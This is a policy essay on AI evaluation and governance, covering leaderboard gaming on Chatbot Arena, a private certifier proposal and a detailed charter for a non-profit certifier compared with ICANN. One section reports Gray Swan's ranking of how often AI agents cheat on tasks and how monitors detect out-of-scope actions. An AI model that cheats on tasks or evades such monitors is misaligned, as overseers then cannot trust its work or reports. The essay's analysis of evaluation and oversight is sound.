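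Singh and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

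Testing many versions can raise a developer's best score even if all the versions are equally good, because scores include luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above their true level. New votes after release should gradually remove that luck, but developers also learn from the tests which style of answer voters like.

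In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked around 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta had misread what they expected of developers. They published a sample of the head-to-head contests and changed their rules.

The Arena's operators rejected much of the study. They said that it contained errors, that their policy on private testing had been public since 2024, and that any developer could use it. They agreed to change how the site selects models for contests but refused to publish scores for unreleased versions, because nobody else could check them. That objection seems weak, since the Arena could publish how many versions each developer tested privately without publishing their scores. Readers would then know to trust a model's score less if it was the best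 of 27 versions than if it was the only one submitted.

The Arena has since become a company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, began selling evaluations to developers that September, and was worth $1.7 billion by January 2026. Its customers now include firms it ranks. An obviously biased ranking would damage the business, which provides some protection. However, a rule that favours frequent customers may not look biased to the people who write it.

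### How Gray Swan ranked the cheaters

In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public ranking of AI agents by how often they cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
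| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A table like this can affect a company's reputation within days. It is much easier to repeat than a METR review, and the financial news site East Money soon reported the figures in China. A business choosing an agent to handle its accounts has reason to care whether the agent cheats half the time, and developers have reason to fix the problem before the next ranking. No law gives Gray Swan this influence, and a developer that thinks a scenario is unfair can only complain to Gray Swan or in public.

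The large differences are more reliable than the small ones. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one of the 25 and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the gap between either of them and Grok.

Testers would report less cheating by the same model if they defined cheating more narrowly or used a weaker monitor to detect it. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's testers count any action that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. They find cases with an AI monitor, which they check against examples that people have identified. They treat their figures as minimums because the monitor can miss some cases.

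Gray Swan also has potential conflicts of interest. It sells security testing to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI came first in the results. There is no evidence that this connection affected the outcome, but the safest way to address suspicion would be for an unconnected group to rerun the scenarios, as Epoch did for o3.

### Licensing private certifiers

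One proposal would give evaluators more formal power. In Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. His alternative works like this:

1. A legislature authorises a public body to license several private certifiers, which must be competent and independent of the industry.
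2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer can choose to join. It picks a certifier, which audits it regularly.
4. While the developer is certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models can't sue it for damages. The protection doesn't cover recklessness or deceit by the developer.
5. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the standards, and the government can withdraw the certifier's licence if it ignores violations.

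This would fix METR's biggest weakness, because a bad result would have consequences for the developer. Developers would also have to grant access to get a benefit they want. But victims would bear part of the burden. Somebody who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI model could no longer sue a certified developer, and the fraudster may be impossible to find. The trade is worthwhile only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for that.

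Joining is optional under Ball's plan, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. Careful developers may therefore be the first to join, although they need oversight least. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes an earlier version in which governments would require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the best-known attempt to put the idea into law. The original bill would have had the Attorney General designate the certifiers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill, which stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. That September, California instead enacted the Transparency in Frontier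 AI Act, which creates no certifiers. No government appears to have licensed a certifier for the most capable models.

A state that sets up certifiers also risks having Congress override its scheme soon afterwards. By October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress had leaked. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

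### Would competition make certifiers better?

Ball wants several certifiers so that they can compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. There is a good argument for this while nobody knows which tests work, because several certifiers might notice different dangers and a single official method could be wrong for years.

But developers choose and probably pay the certifiers, so certifiers may also compete by being easy to satisfy. Other industries give reasons to worry:

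- Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as the rating agency Fitch took market share from its two larger rivals, their ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.
- Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

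Shopping around for a certifier can weaken standards even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe developer that can quietly try three certifiers has a 27% chance of getting at least one certificate, rising to 41% with five. Private testing at Chatbot Arena raises scores in a similar way. The obvious remedy is to make developers disclose every application, including failed ones.

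Ball's most important safeguard against a race to the bottom is the threat that a certifier could lose its licence, but this threat may be hard to carry out. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, withdrawing its licence could leave those developers without legal protection all at once, and they would lobby hard against it. The government would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit, though the plan was partly meant to make such expertise unnecessary.

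Changing who chooses the auditor seems more promising. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant hired and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. The experiment tested all of these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and far fewer people could recheck an AI evaluation.

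## A worked charter for a private AI certifier, and objections to borrowing from ICANN

A non-profit could certify frontier models without the government licence in Ball's plan, if enough customers and insurers required its certificates. It would face many of ICANN's problems, but people who know ICANN disagree about whether anyone should copy it.

### ICANN as a precedent

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, counts ICANN among the successes of technology policy. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) quotes her praise for "normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work" but objects that ICANN handles an exceptionally narrow and easily defined class of disputes.

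Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, also calls ICANN a success. He judges it by principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well, such as clear boundaries and penalties that grow with the offence. Harré lists the removal of directors among ICANN's penalties, but nobody has ever used that power. He doesn't examine what happened to people who won their cases.

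Sophia Bekele, who won a ruling over .africa but didn't get the domain, thinks those people are the best evidence. In her CircleID article, she writes that one winner received $235,000 in fees but still didn't get .inc, .llc or .llp. By her account, a case over .persiangulf ran for 11 years before anyone noticed that the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018. She wants an AI body that can examine staff misconduct, guards against procedural traps, preserves evidence and gives the Global South a part in writing the rules.

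Bekele criticised Charles Mok for holding ICANN up as a model, but Mok denies doing so. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Mok argues that ICANN grew out of unusually good conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the work, and the internet's pioneers were there to design a successor. Domain names also had to be unique, so a charge on each one could fund the institution. Mok thinks AI governance should copy ICANN's wide participation but find its own way to achieve it. Bekele answered that Mok had called ICANN a "potential model" in 2024, so Mok's view may have changed.

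Harding and Harré mainly judge ICANN by whether people with different interests can run something together, while Bekele judges it by what remedy a wronged person gets. ICANN has done much better at shared governance than at providing remedies. A new body could therefore keep ICANN's broad participation and replace its weak remedies.

### The charter

Suppose six developers sign contracts with a new non-profit certifier. It tests a named version of a model and the safeguards around it, and each certificate lasts a year. The certifier's income is $40 million a year, roughly half the £66 million that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports for the UK's AI Security Institute.

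Five outside groups oversee the certifier: safety researchers, consumer organisations, businesses that use AI, insurers, and public services such as hospitals. Each group picks one director, and those five directors pick two more. Developers get no seats. Every number here and in the table is a design choice.

| Clause | Design choice | Earlier result behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Certify models against published standards for severe risks, and do nothing else | ICANN's Mission clause lists its powers |
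| Amendments | Six of seven directors and three of five groups must agree, and silence means no | The same kind of rule protects ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws |
| Appointment | Three-year terms; the tribunal fills any seat left empty for 60 days | Anthropic's trust lost its majority through an empty seat |
| Removal | A group can remove the director it chose; three groups can remove the whole board, and the tribunal names caretakers | ICANN's groups would have to agree on 15 replacements |
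| Standing | Anyone harmed, and any non-profit with two years' work on AI risks | ICANN dismissed the trademark lawyers' complaint for lack of harm |
| Tribunal | Nine members, three per case; no certificates until all nine are in place | ICANN's standing panel took 11 years |
| Interim relief | An emergency ruling within 3 days; a suspension lasts 14 days unless a panel extends it | Price caps stayed off throughout Namecheap's case |
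| Deadlines | Eight weeks for an application, 60 days for a ruling, 30 days for a fresh decision | ICANN's target for a ruling is six months, and well-known cases took 16 or more |
| Default | If the fresh decision is late, the panel makes it; if a ruling is late, a challenged certificate lapses | ICANN's board had no deadline for deciding on .web |
| Remedies | A panel can cancel a decision, and order a result if the standards allow only one | ICANN's panels can only recommend |
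| Legal costs | 3% of income helps complainants who can't pay, up to $150,000 each | Namecheap's panel alone cost about $856,000 |
| Funding | No payer provides more than 20% of income | Two firms provide 38% of ICANN's |
| Disclosure | Publish every application, including failed ones, and who ran each test | A developer could quietly try several certifiers |
| Reviews | Every two years on a fixed date; the tribunal appoints the team if the groups don't | ICANN's board postponed a review that was due in 2024 |
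| Transfer | After a failed review or insolvency, three groups can move the work within 90 days | Moving the IANA work needs at least four supermajority votes in each of two councils |

### A narrow task in a fast industry

Chesterman's objection is a good reason for a narrow mission clause. ICANN's panels can usually tell whether someone followed a domain rule, but nobody can prove that a model is safe. The certifier would therefore decide only whether a model passed specified tests under specified conditions. This gives the tribunal a question it can answer, but people would then argue about who writes the tests.

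The certifier should also state on each certificate how much it proves, because customers may assume it proves much more than it does. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, the top two of which they considered not yet feasible in January 2026. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

Some people will object that the AI industry moves too fast for ICANN's methods. That would be true of the amendment rule if it covered the tests, because a change fails if the groups don't respond, which could leave the certifier using outdated tests on new models. The board can therefore change the tests by itself with 30 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency. Changes to the mission, deadlines, tribunal and reviews need the groups' approval, so this board couldn't pause a review as ICANN's did.

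A charter that is hard to change can also preserve its drafters' mistakes. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which studies international bodies, warns that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than having several uncoordinated ones, because an ineffective body may survive and block better ones. It suggests sunset clauses and regular renegotiation, so this charter expires after six years unless three groups renew it. That term allows time for three reviews, but opponents of a good certifier could also end it by persuading three groups not to renew it.

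### Fees, shareholders and the right to leave

A registry can't stop paying ICANN while it runs a top-level domain, but an AI developer could leave the certifier and keep selling its model. In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld points out that a single DNS root makes capture feasible. People can copy and retrain AI models whose weights are published, so he doubts any single control point will bind everyone. He suggests watching the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and the rules companies must comply with.

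The certificate could become a control point of this kind if insurers and governments required it. The certifier would then have real power over developers, who would have more reason to try to capture it.

In *FW* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of Mok's article, Alejandro Pisanty of Mexico's national university expects powerful companies to accept oversight only when they fear something stricter, and then to choose the weakest version available. He adds that somebody needs a reason to pay for the institution. Shareholders make this harder, because they will ask what a certificate earns and may want to leave after the first expensive refusal.

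The contracts therefore require 12 months' notice to leave, and open cases continue during that time. This protection is limited. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that a contract is least binding in the most important cases, because a developer facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

The 20% cap comes from Brundage and colleagues' outline of a body that would judge developers' public answers about who controls AI systems. They note that other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees, but that frontier AI may have too few clients for such a low limit. If everyone pays equally, a 20% cap requires at least five payers, and a 10% cap requires ten. With exactly five, one departure would raise the others' shares to 25%, so this charter starts with six.

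The certifier also needs a reserve, so that a threat to leave doesn't immediately endanger salaries. Rosenbacke and colleagues want two years of funding in place before their body publishes any judgement. The same rule would suit a certifier. The certifier would pay outside testers from the common pool and assign them at random, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### Complaints, secrets and emergencies

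Because public-interest groups can complain without showing harm, a company could pay a friendly group to attack a competitor's certificate. Each group may therefore have only one open case, and it must name whoever is funding it. A rich company could still get around the limit by paying several groups.

To address Bekele's complaints about lost evidence and procedural traps, the tribunal publishes the main evidence even if the parties settle, and nobody has to give up the right to sue. The contracts also bar the certifier and developers from using a complainant's arguments about the tribunal's powers to block a later lawsuit, which ICANN did in the .africa dispute. A judge might not accept that promise, but it would discourage the certifier and developers from trying. At least three tribunal members must come from Africa, Asia or Latin America, since only one of ICANN's first 12 panelists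 came from outside North America and Europe.

Some evidence has to stay secret, such as a description of how a model helped with a cyberattack, which someone could use to repeat the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an organisation withhold the contents of a decision record for a stated reason and period, but the organisation could never hide the fact that the record exists. Under the charter, secrecy lasts 12 months unless the tribunal renews it.

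When a complainant can't see the evidence, the tribunal also appoints a special advocate, a lawyer who reads the secret material and argues for the complainant without revealing it. British courts use special advocates in some national-security cases. The arrangement is imperfect because the advocate can't ask the complainant about the secret evidence, which may decide the case.

Strong review could also slow urgent safety action. The certifier can therefore suspend a certificate it has issued immediately, without the tribunal's approval. The developer can appeal but can't get a temporary certificate in the meantime.

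These rules favour caution, but they could be very expensive for an innocent developer. Anthropic's recent revenue was $16.8 billion a quarter. If a tenth of that depended on a certificate, a 14-day suspension would cost the company about $256 million, more than six years of the certifier's income. The certifier couldn't afford to compensate a developer for a mistake of that size, so the charter provides only for a refund of fees.

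### Two disputes

Both cases are imaginary. In the first, the certifier refuses to certify a mid-sized developer because its model helped a tester plan a cyberattack. The developer says the tester had switched off a filter that customers can't switch off. In the second, a public-interest group learns from the published list of tests that the certifier accepted a developer's own biological-risk test, although the certifier's standards required an outside one.

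| Step | Refused developer | Disputed certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certifier decides | Refuses on 28 February 2028, eight weeks after the application | Grants the certificate on 3 July 2028 |
| Complaint | 13 March | 17 July |
| Emergency ruling | Not available | 20 July: no suspension |
| Panel rules | 8 May: cancels the refusal | 11 September: cancels the certificate from 9 October |
| Fresh decision | 5 June: certificate granted after a new test | 9 October: certificate refused after an outside test |
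| Time from complaint to fresh decision | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Assumed cost | $590,000 | $630,000 |

The estimated costs for each case are $90,000 for the panel, $200,000 for the new test and $150,000 for each side's lawyers. The second case also needs a special advocate, at $40,000. The certifier would pay everything except the first developer's lawyers, a total of $1.07 million for the two cases. That is less than 3% of its income, so it could afford a few such cases a year. Its fund for complainants could support eight complainants at the maximum amount.

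Both complainants get the outcome they wanted, and much faster than the complainants against ICANN did. But the developer still loses 14 weeks of sales to customers who require the certificate. If those sales are worth $20 million a month, it loses about $64 million, which the tribunal can't give back. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors before an auditor's findings become final. This step would have avoided the case if the certifier had accepted the developer's correction.

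The group won, but customers relied on an unsafe model's certificate for 14 weeks because the emergency panelist had left it in place. The panelist did so because the group had shown that the certifier skipped a test, but not that the model was dangerous, which only the skipped test could have shown. If the developer had published the weights in August, cancelling the certificate would have achieved very little.

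The panelist could have suspended the certificate whenever a required test was missing. That would probably be the right rule for the gravest risks, but applying it to every missing document would let a company halt a rival's business over a clerical error. The certifier could reduce the problem by issuing no certificate until someone not involved in the decision had checked the list of tests.

### Where the charter still fails

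The tribunal can enforce the certifier's standards but can't rule on whether they are good enough. If the group in the second case had objected that the required test was too easy, it would have lost. Each of the five outside groups can call one public hearing a year to question the board about matters like this. The board doesn't have to change the tests afterwards, but three of the groups could replace the directors if they agreed that the answers were bad.

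Strict standards may also keep developers away. Cihon and colleagues describe a choice between wide participation and demanding rules in international agreements, and a voluntary certifier faces the same choice. After the refusal in October, the second developer could give notice that it was leaving, keep selling the model and announce that it had joined a certifier with more reasonable standards. Only a law or customers jointly refusing to buy the model could stop it.

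The transfer clause works only if another certifier exists. Cihon and colleagues note that a single institution is easier to lobby, and that several are unlikely to fail at the same time. But rich companies can afford to send people to all of them, and developers can choose the one that suits them best. The charter allows competitors and requires the certifier to keep a copy of its records with one of them, much as registries deposit their data for an emergency operator.

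A successor would need staff as well as records. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. The successor would probably have to hire many of the failed certifier's people, which would help if the board had caused the failure but hurt if the staff had. Ball suggests limiting the share of a certifier's staff who come from the AI industry, which would make the certifier more independent but even harder to staff.

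The certifier would also have no power over a developer that sold only to an army. Mok asks whether holding governments and their armed forces responsible deserves more attention than holding developers responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures make military AI budgets conditional on public answers about who can stop a system. No private certifier could impose that condition on a military budget.
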